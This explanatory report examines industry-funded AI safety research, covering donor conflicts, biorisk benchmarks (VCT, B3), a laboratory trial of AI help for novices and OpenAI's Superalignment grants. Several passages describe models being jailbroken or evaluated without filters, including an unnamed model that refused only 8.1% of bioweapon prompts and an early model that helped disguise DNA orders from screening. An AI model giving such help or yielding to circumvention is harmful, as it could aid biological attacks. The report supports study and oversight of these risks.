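Two of the four philanthropic donors had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies, so the donors may balance the companies' influence less than they seem to. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million, and Schmidt took part in it. Anthropic (2021) announced the round more than two years before the fund began. Tallinn also joined the next round, according to Anthropic. The announcements do not give the size of either man's stake, and it is unclear how much each still holds. Schmidt had a further tie to the companies as a former head of Google.

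A stake in Anthropic does not show that either man wanted research to go easy on AI companies. Tallinn has said that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on making it safer, and an investor who fears the technology may want stricter tests than the companies do. It is reasonable to call this money philanthropic, but it is not independent of the industry, because his ability to give grows with the value of companies that such tests could damage.

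Tallinn also had ties to one recipient, Faculty AI. In 2020 his investment company held just under 9% of the firm, according to British company filings reported by Fortune (2020). He had also given it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time of the donation. Faculty won its second-round grant in 2025. There is no sign that he took part in the choice, and he may have sold his shares by then. A pooled fund's conflict-of-interest policy should cover donors with a stake in an applicant, and this fund's policy may well have done so.

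The other two philanthropic donors, the McGovern and Packard foundations, have no comparable tie on record, though large endowments often include shares in companies such as Microsoft and Google. The size of Packard's donation is not public, so McGovern's $1 million is the only known amount from a donor with no reported stake in the four companies.

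## Two biological-risk benchmarks from the first round

The Forum presents two finished pieces of research as results of the fund: SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and Nemesys Insights' prompts about bacterial weapons. AI companies widely use the VCT and report scores on it when they release models. The bacterial benchmark has been used far less, probably in part because experts have to mark the answers by hand.

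### How virologists wrote the VCT

SecureBio wanted to measure how well a model can troubleshoot failed experiments. A researcher whose experiment has failed typically tells a colleague what she did, shows a picture of the result and asks what went wrong. A good reply often depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and conversation and seldom write down, so exam questions about textbook facts mostly don't test it.

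According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. SecureBio recruited many of them at a virology conference. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate research experience and had almost six years on average. Other experts then checked and edited each question under double-blind review, in which writer and reviewer do not know each other's names. Finally, non-experts tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

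The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, as well as closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. SecureBio says the VCT does not measure hazard as such, because it covers only standard techniques that scientists use daily for legitimate research.

### Experts' scores and models' scores

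To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their specialties and gave each a matching set of questions. The virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on their matched sets.

Scores have risen since then. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 below comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks published results. The last two figures come from SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI models, including those reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

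| Test-taker | Date | VCT score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | Published 2025 | 22.1% (average) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | 100% |

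According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest model SecureBio has tested is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology benchmarks and no distinct step up in capability.

The experts' average of 22.1% is surprisingly low for questions in their own field. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer in the key records the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual virologists were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. A model trained on the writing of the whole field may identify it better. The marking may also lower scores, because a multiple-response test requires every correct answer to be selected, so a virologist with a mostly correct diagnosis can still be marked wrong.

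The baseline did not allow experts to consult colleagues, as a laboratory scientist can. In March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how well experts do on the VCT when they work as a group (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*). If a small group could match the best models, the 2025 result would mean that a chatbot can replace help from colleagues, which is still a serious finding but a narrower one than "AI knows more than virologists".

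The answer key now limits what the test can measure. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it. Occasional errors in the key matter little while models score below experts, but once models outscore every expert, some answers marked wrong may be right, and nobody knows how far below 100% the highest meaningful score is. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his 2026 farewell as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe describes this as a general problem with tests that experts write. He would rather give models tasks such as predicting the outcomes of new experiments, where the results provide the answers.

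The VCT can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, since the best scores are only a little above half. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, found that many biology benchmark tasks can no longer do this, although a set of difficult ones still can. SecureBio said in July 2026 that it would soon release a successor, VCT-2.

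### Does a high score mean practical ability?

The main objection to the VCT is that a written test can measure only what a model can tell someone, while making a weapon also takes physical skill, equipment and time. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that people acquire some laboratory skills only by doing the work. They also argue that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed.

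Ho and Berg concluded that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that the meaning of a good result is unclear because benchmarks nearly always leave out real-world complications. They still thought the VCT substantially more informative than the two other biology benchmarks that companies used most, because it targets practical knowledge relevant to animal viruses. They thank two SecureBio researchers, among others, for comments. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) introduced a review that is mostly about the gap between test results and risk.

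SecureBio partly accepts a related objection, that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists expect people to fail on without experienced help. On tacit knowledge, Donoughe wrote that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their expertise into words. Ho and Berg partly agree, noting that much tacit knowledge is not physical.

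These are good reasons to take the scores seriously, but they don't show that a beginner with a chatbot would succeed. Almost all of SecureBio's contributors expected that a model that matched them on VCT-like problems would make them much more productive, yet all of them said they didn't use such models in their work. Testing their forecast requires watching people work in a laboratory, as in the trial that the Forum finances with Sentinel Bio.

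Some of the test's supporters claimed more than it can establish. One example is *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary associated with the Center for AI Safety, which helped produce the VCT. It argued that publicly available models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because a few hundred top virologists once had these skills and hundreds of millions of people can now get them from a chatbot. That conclusion follows only if a model that scores well on the VCT gives its users those skills, which is disputed.

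### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights and its partner Frontier Design Group developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3). The three papers that had been awaiting an information hazard review came out in December 2025.

The first paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), criticises earlier benchmarks as long lists of unconnected questions. A model that failed 75% of the questions would have a reassuring overall score, even if the 25% it answered correctly together explained how to complete one dangerous task. The paper also argues that earlier tests paid too little attention to non-biological parts of a plot, such as avoiding detection, and to low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack and would gain more from help.

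The B3 therefore follows the stages of a possible attack. Its nine top-level categories run from the decision to seek a weapon, through acquiring and producing it, to delivery and secrecy. Each category divides into elements, then tasks, then the questions an attacker might have, and finally the exact prompts for the model. An evaluator can add up results at any level and see which stage a model would help with most.

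*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts. The team wrote some with the help of web research and took others from red teaming and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates and weak prompts, and kept those on which a model might offer something that an ordinary search does not. A prompt could qualify because the information might not be online at all, because a search gave a wrong answer, or because finding everything would have taken hours. This left 1,010 prompts.

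*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run on one openly available model. The team used known methods of getting round refusals, and the model refused only 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts, some in microbiology and others in biodefence or covert operations, rated the resulting 942 answers for accuracy, completeness and danger on scales from 0 to 10. They also judged how new each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it.

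The answers were mostly correct but lacked detail. They averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. About 10% scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% scored at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biological risk. They gave it an overall grade of B+ for evaluators concerned by scores of 6 or higher, and A- for those concerned only by scores of 8 or higher.

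Two inconsistencies in the paper make these grades less reliable. The paper ends with a table for converting percentages into letter grades, but the team seems to have swapped its columns when grading. Using the table as printed gives about a C instead of the B+. The headings are probably wrong, since a strict scale makes more sense for the higher threshold. The figures for the most cautious of the three measures also conflict. This measure counts an answer if experts found it dangerous or found it both accurate and complete. Overall, 47.6% of answers met this test at the lower threshold, but the breakdown by category shows at least 75% in every category, which is impossible if both sets of figures measure the same thing.

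The trial also relies on experts' estimates of uplift, because nobody tried to use the answers. Ackerman and colleagues treat a high-rated answer as a sign of uplift because they had chosen prompts that ordinary search handles badly. The trial tested only one model, so its grades can't be compared with another model's.

The team withheld the model's name because the model refused so rarely that naming it might have helped someone looking for such a model. It also did not list the 124 prompts that drew the most dangerous answers. The full dataset, which the Forum had described as forthcoming along with the papers, does not seem to be public. The review has therefore allowed publication of the method and the summary results, which seems about right for this material, although outsiders cannot check the prompts.

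### Who uses the two benchmarks

Ho and Berg reviewed the publications of eight developers and found that, by June 2025, the VCT was one of the three most common biological tests in the documents that companies publish with new models. Anthropic reports VCT scores in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeOverBench, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

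Some companies that use these benchmarks do not help pay for the fund. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI's safety framework names the VCT among its benchmarks. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results on the VCT's text-only questions for the company's first open-weight model. The report cautions that these results measure knowledge and do not show whether a model could help someone through a whole attack.

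Showing that a benchmark score changed a developer's decision is harder than reporting the score. The VCT team sent its results to the main AI developers months before publishing them in April 2025. Chow described the companies' responses in the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI acknowledged the study in a draft risk framework and said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards on virology questions. OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological misuse to o3 and o4-mini, but its statement did not credit the VCT. Anthropic published its scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

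A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Anthropic had run ten kinds of biological evaluation on the model. The VCT fits that reasoning well, but outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the decision.

There is less evidence about whether governments use the VCT. The Frontier Model Forum says regulators can obtain the dataset, and Ben Mueller of SecureBio wrote in July 2026 that all major government AI agencies work with SecureBio's AI team. He did not name the agencies or say that any of them uses the VCT.

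The bacterial benchmark has had much less visible influence. No AI company seems to have published a score on it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that do biological research, praises it as an important step towards realistic threat scenarios, but uses the older Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark for its own comparison because that was the most standard one. Cost is a likely reason, since the B3 needs a panel of specialists who each read 200 to 400 answers, while a developer can run an automatically marked test overnight on every version of a model. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the B3 is still far cheaper than red teaming. They also consider the lack of an answer key an advantage, because a model cannot learn the answers in training.

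### What the companies got for their money

The VCT bears on who sets the research agenda, because the fund paid for work that at least some of the companies had already asked for. Mueller wrote that SecureBio's AI programme began "in response to demand from frontier AI firms" that needed to understand what their models could do in biology, and he credits the Forum's "generous support" for the test. SecureBio was hiring for the project in spring 2024, just as Meridian began making grants. SecureBio might have found the money elsewhere, and the size of its grant is not public.

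The findings were less comfortable for the companies, because the study ranked their products by name and showed that models anyone could use outperformed most virologists. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that companies would be reckless not to have good safeguards within six months. Still, the Forum's annual report features the VCT and links to the TIME article.

That is real evidence against the fear that a company-financed fund would suppress bad news, although it is only one case. The finding that a model outperforms expert virologists is a warning, but it also makes the product look capable, and it concerns a danger that the companies were already discussing in public. A study showing that one donor's safeguards failed while a rival's worked would be a harder test of the fund's independence.

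SecureBio now does work closer to that kind. OpenAI gave it models before release for SecureBio's 2026 reports, including "railfree" versions, which have neither refusal training nor outside filters. The fund's calls for proposals never offered this access. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that an early version with its filters off rarely refused to help disguise DNA orders from safety screening, unlike earlier models with their filters off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. SecureBio published an account of this on 2 December 2026, about two weeks after the model's release. SecureBio says it controls its methods, but OpenAI decides whether to give it access to the next model.

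## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Written tests such as SecureBio's leave out the practical part of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI models help beginners with that part. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let about half of them use AI models. Most earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had been short or had ten participants or fewer. The Forum helped pay for the trial.

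### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial of novices with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

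The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials themselves. They attempted five tasks, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA.

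Before the participants began, the team publicly registered its main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. It registered the full statistical plan after the trial had started, but before the analysts learned who had used AI. The participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced each one, because two couriers had collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together.

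### The results

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The table combines figures from the paper with rounded ones from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
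| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The main comparison had a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four. The cell culture result was much closer to the usual cut-off of 0.05 (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

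These results suggest that AI helped, but the evidence is fairly weak. The team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that one result looks significant by luck. It also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double both cell culture P values.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way.

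### Why nine completions settle so little

When planning the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. A gap that wide would have been easy to detect with 75 people in each group. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

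The 95% range for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

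The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, what share of novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%.

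The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. The results changed their risk estimates only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak of human origin in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) had been 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

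The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons for the surprising result. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong. Models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and beginners have trouble spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

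### Where the money came from

Hong and colleagues acknowledge grants from the Forum, Sentinel Bio (a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics) and the Packard Foundation, without giving amounts. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote that it cost $1.9 million in an essay published by his employer, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. That is about four times the average second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund.

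The Forum probably paid its share from its own budget, not from the fund. Two weeks before the trial began, the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* credited the two first-round benchmarks to the fund but said, under a separate heading, that the Forum itself was financing the laboratory study with Sentinel Bio. The Forum's annual report also distinguishes its work with the fund from "direct funding to grantees". Active Site is not among the second-round recipients, and the fund made those grants after the trial had ended.

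A little evidence suggests that the fund may have supported the trial. The Frontier Model Forum lists the June announcement among the news on the fund's page, but the announcement also covers the two benchmarks, so it would belong there anyway. Packard supports both the fund and the trial, but it could have given to each separately. Ten of the 12 first-round recipients remain unnamed, so there is a small possibility that Active Site was one of them. The Forum's tax return for the period should show whether it was, but the only return on Siviq covers a period ending in June 2024.

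The distinction matters because the Forum, unlike the fund, has no philanthropic donors. Its share of the trial's funding appears to have come entirely from companies, including Amazon and Meta. Sentinel Bio and Packard also helped pay for the trial, so its backers as a whole were more mixed.

### Who decided what

The Forum's members needed an answer to the trial's research question. In May 2025 the Forum had published a brief on how capable in biology a model must be before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, and a trial with novices helps to show whether a model has reached that point. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the design or running of the trial. They also thank 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, among others, for help with study design and operations.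 There is no public record of what those employees suggested or whether the team took their advice.

The Forum seems to have awarded its grant without an open competition. That is easier to defend for this trial than for a benchmark, since few groups could have run it. Righetti writes that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum considered another team or design.

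The researchers had far better access to models than applicants to the fund, which offered no special access in its calls for proposals. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so the companies must have cooperated. Participants also got new models during the trial, including GPT-5 on the day of its release. The models may still have refused some requests, because removing a classifier does not undo the training that teaches a model to refuse.

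Control over publication is the weakest point. The Frontier Model Forum had left the release of the results to what it called an "independent advisory board". Hong and colleagues confirm that the board authorised publication, but add that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. The ten members listed by Active Site include Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. His membership means the board was not independent of the Forum, even if eight other members have no such tie to a funder.

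Some review of this kind is reasonable, since attackers might have learned which tools to use from a trial that found a large benefit. Nothing suggests that the board held the paper back. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, with results for every task and the analysis code. But the board's rules are unpublished, so it is unclear whether Meserole had a vote or whether one member could have blocked publication. The Forum could have raised its concerns about dangerous information without a seat on the board that decided on publication.

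The paper's full statement on competing interests is "The authors do not declare any competing interests." This may well be correct, because such statements usually concern the authors' own finances, and the paper discloses the grants and the two board seats elsewhere. But a reader who checked only that statement would not learn that companies whose models were tested had helped fund and design the trial.

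### Could the funders have bought a reassuring answer?

Companies that sell AI to the public benefit from a finding that AI gives novices little help, and studies in other fields have often produced results that favour their sponsors. How much should that count against this trial?

Blinding and registration rule out the cruder ways of biasing the trial. The assessors were not told whose samples they were marking, so they could not have marked down the AI group's. Because the main outcome was registered in advance, the team could not have chosen a reassuring one after seeing the results. The team did change some rules, such as lowering the standard for success in virus production after the sessions had ended and replacing the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to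 favour one group. The one-sided test also made a benefit from AI easier to find, which a sponsor worried about the result would not want.

A subtler method would be to pay for a trial too small to detect an effect. This trial was too small, but the evidence suggests an honest mistake. Under the team's assumptions, about 150 people would be enough, and the outside forecasters also expected far more successes than there were. The pooled analysis, which no registered plan required, made the results look less reassuring.

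Neither safeguard applies to choices made before registration. The team chose people with almost no laboratory experience, gave them four hours of training in using AI, and let them use it only during sessions. A determined attacker would have more practice and would not stop after eight weeks. The models came from three companies, so the trial did not test specialised AI tools for biologists or a freely downloadable model that someone had retrained for biology. The same methods might have produced a much larger effect with other people, more time or other tools.

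Other choices made success easier. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning task and let participants practise the stages separately, without joining them into one project. Safety explains some of these choices, since no ethics board would let beginners make a dangerous virus. It is hard to say whether the overall design made AI look more or less useful than it would be to a real attacker, and nothing on record shows that a funder pushed it in either direction. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

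In his essay for METR, Righetti still urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because reliable ones take months to build. He wants trials like this one about every six months, and suggests that AI companies pool money for them or that government AI safety institutes run them. He thinks staff with the right skills are scarcer than money. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, but notes that models often outscore experts on a benchmark within months, after which it can no longer be used to rule out a danger.

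### The same models, tested at a desk

Novices did much better with AI in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

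The desk study's models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which the laboratory trial also used, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A model can supply the whole answer to a written problem, so a novice could do well by copying, and in the desk study models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to recognise unhealthy cells or notice that the model's advice was wrong.

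The desk study also has weaknesses, including its small sample of 57 participants. Ten of them, from non-scientific backgrounds, did the multiple-choice and written problems, alternating between AI and no AI, while the 47 with programming skills typically did one longer task each. Some participants found a few of the questions online. Even so, the lower end of the range is a more than twofold gain, too large for these flaws alone to explain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two studies and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

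The desk study also complicates the suspicion about funders. Its authors came mainly from SecureBio, which has received two grants from the AI Safety Fund, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Despite these ties to the industry, they published an alarming result that developers were unlikely to welcome. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, even with safeguards in place.

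### Are novices the right people to test?

Some biosecurity researchers think the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree can ask a model precise questions and notice bad answers, so AI should help such a person sooner than it helps a beginner. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognize the danger late. Two past cases give the argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

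Novices are worth studying because they far outnumber experts. Some experts could already do harm without AI, whereas a tool that made beginners competent would greatly enlarge the pool of possible attackers. The arguments for studying novices and experts are both sound, but they call for different trials. The novice trial was easier to run because beginners all know very little, while a recent graduate and a professor of virology may differ in skill by far more than AI could change the performance of either. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Righetti agrees that his trial covered only one kind of threat and wants pilot studies with experts to begin now.

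### The 2026 study

Active Site has since run or begun a second study of novices. The group says in MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research placements, that it expects to have chat logs, weekly notebook entries and task results from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.) The group lists work with experts only as an area under consideration. No results or funders' names seem to be public yet.

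After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% completed them with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak would rise to 0.7%, according to Parry and colleagues. A repeat with about 75 people per group could detect a difference that large but would probably miss a rise to 7%.

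## Grants given by single companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that pay into the AI Safety Fund also give money to outside researchers separately. OpenAI's grants are easier to trace than Anthropic's because OpenAI's non-profit parent has to disclose the grants it makes. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $1 million to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund and about $4.9 million in grants under OpenAI's own programme, the Superalignment Fast Grants.

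The $1 million is a figure for one company's contribution to the fund, which the Forum has never published. This grant, McGovern's $1 million and the $1 million that probably came from Tallinn make up $3 million of the fund's $12 million. OpenAI may have given more in another year or through its commercial arm.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. OpenAI used "superalignment" for the same problem in systems much smarter than people, and in July 2023 it set up a team of that name to work on it. *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers on 14 December 2023, seven weeks after the launch of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's partner in the programme was Eric Schmidt, who also donated to the AI Safety Fund.

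OpenAI predicted in its call for applications, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. Developers mostly train models to behave well by having people rate the models' answers. OpenAI argued that this might stop working once people could no longer judge the answers, for instance when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code.

Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI named three main directions:

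- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, as a superhuman model would have to learn from people. Researchers study whether it can do better than its supervisor or only copies the supervisor's mistakes.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers examine what happens inside a model, perhaps well enough to build a lie detector for AI.
- **Scalable oversight.** Meridian later asked for work on this too, in its call on AI agents.

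OpenAI also welcomed work on other subjects, including evaluations and honesty. But weak-to-strong generalisation was the team's newest idea, and its first paper on the subject came out the same week as the call. Collin Burns, a team member, had previewed the paper in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where he mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. OpenAI later moved that money into the Fast Grants.

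OpenAI was therefore paying outsiders to take up a line of research that it had just opened. It wanted newcomers to the field and required no experience in alignment. This was an intended agenda effect. It may well have been good for a small field, but OpenAI's own researchers had decided which research was promising.

### Speed and competition

The programme was much faster on paper than the AI Safety Fund, as a comparison with the fund's second round shows.

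| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Time to apply | About nine weeks | Six to nine weeks |
| From deadline to decision | Four weeks (promised) | About ten months |
| From approval to payment | One month (target) | Not published |
| Largest grant on offer | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Success rate | Below 2% | Below 11% |

The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives the success rate for the Fast Grants. Oxford and the recipients listed on the tax return make at least 14 winners, so OpenAI must have received more than 700 applications. A long form would have wasted a great deal of researchers' time at those odds, but OpenAI told applicants to keep the main application short.

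When Rintamaki, a blogger, suggested changes to the programme in a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that they would turn fast grants into "an NIH process", referring to the slow, thorough reviews of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The commenter thought an application form should identify the best applicants quickly, not push them to think about questions that somebody considers neglected. That is a fair defence of a short form, but a fast programme run this way will mostly fund what applicants already want to do, or what the funder has told them it likes.

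### Who paid, and who received the money

A commenter on another forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme. The tax return gives this some support. OpenAI's non-profit received just over $5 million in contributions in 2023 and less than $5,000 in 2024. If the 2023 money was Schmidt's half of the $10 million, it was enough to cover every Superalignment grant on the 2024 return. The return does not identify the donor, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, Schmidt largely paid for a programme in which OpenAI chose the questions and the winners.

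The return lists 14 payments to 13 recipients, ranging from $102,000 to $950,000. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received the two largest, which made up almost two-fifths of the total. Twelve of the recipients are universities or research institutes that train graduate students, and the other is EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Academic institutions make up a much larger share here than in the AI Safety Fund's second round, where universities won four of the 11 grants.

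About half of the $10 million does not appear on the return. OpenAI's non-profit reported no grants to foreign organisations or to individuals, so OpenAI must have paid Oxford's award and any student fellowships from another account or in another year. Some of the reported payments may also be first instalments, because OpenAI planned to pay certain multi-year grants annually.

The terms gave researchers considerable freedom. OpenAI asked for a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end, and expected grantees to make their results public. It generally treated university grants as gifts, which normally give a donor weaker claims on the work than a research contract does. It limited overheads to 10% of direct costs, far less than large American universities charge on federal grants.

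This research posed less risk to OpenAI than the kind the AI Safety Fund supports. A better way to supervise AI would help the company no matter who discovered it, and a method that failed would not make ChatGPT look dangerous. The programme's liberal terms are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a grantee testing its products.

### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications closed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month. Aschenbrenner had gone in April.

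At least some of the grants survived after the team ceased to exist. The University of Oxford announced its award half a year later, in November 2024. The money was to support Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose plan for interpretability research was the core of the proposal. The announcement came almost nine months after the deadline, which raises doubt about the promised speed. The university may have been slow to publish the news, or the two sides may have taken months to agree on terms.

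The upheaval put the grantees' contact with OpenAI at greater risk than their money. OpenAI had said it would invite winners to an online workspace with its alignment researchers and arrange office hours, but several of the people who designed the programme were gone within months. OpenAI had also said it hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. The loss of an interested funder makes renewal less likely for doctoral students, whose projects may last three or four years.

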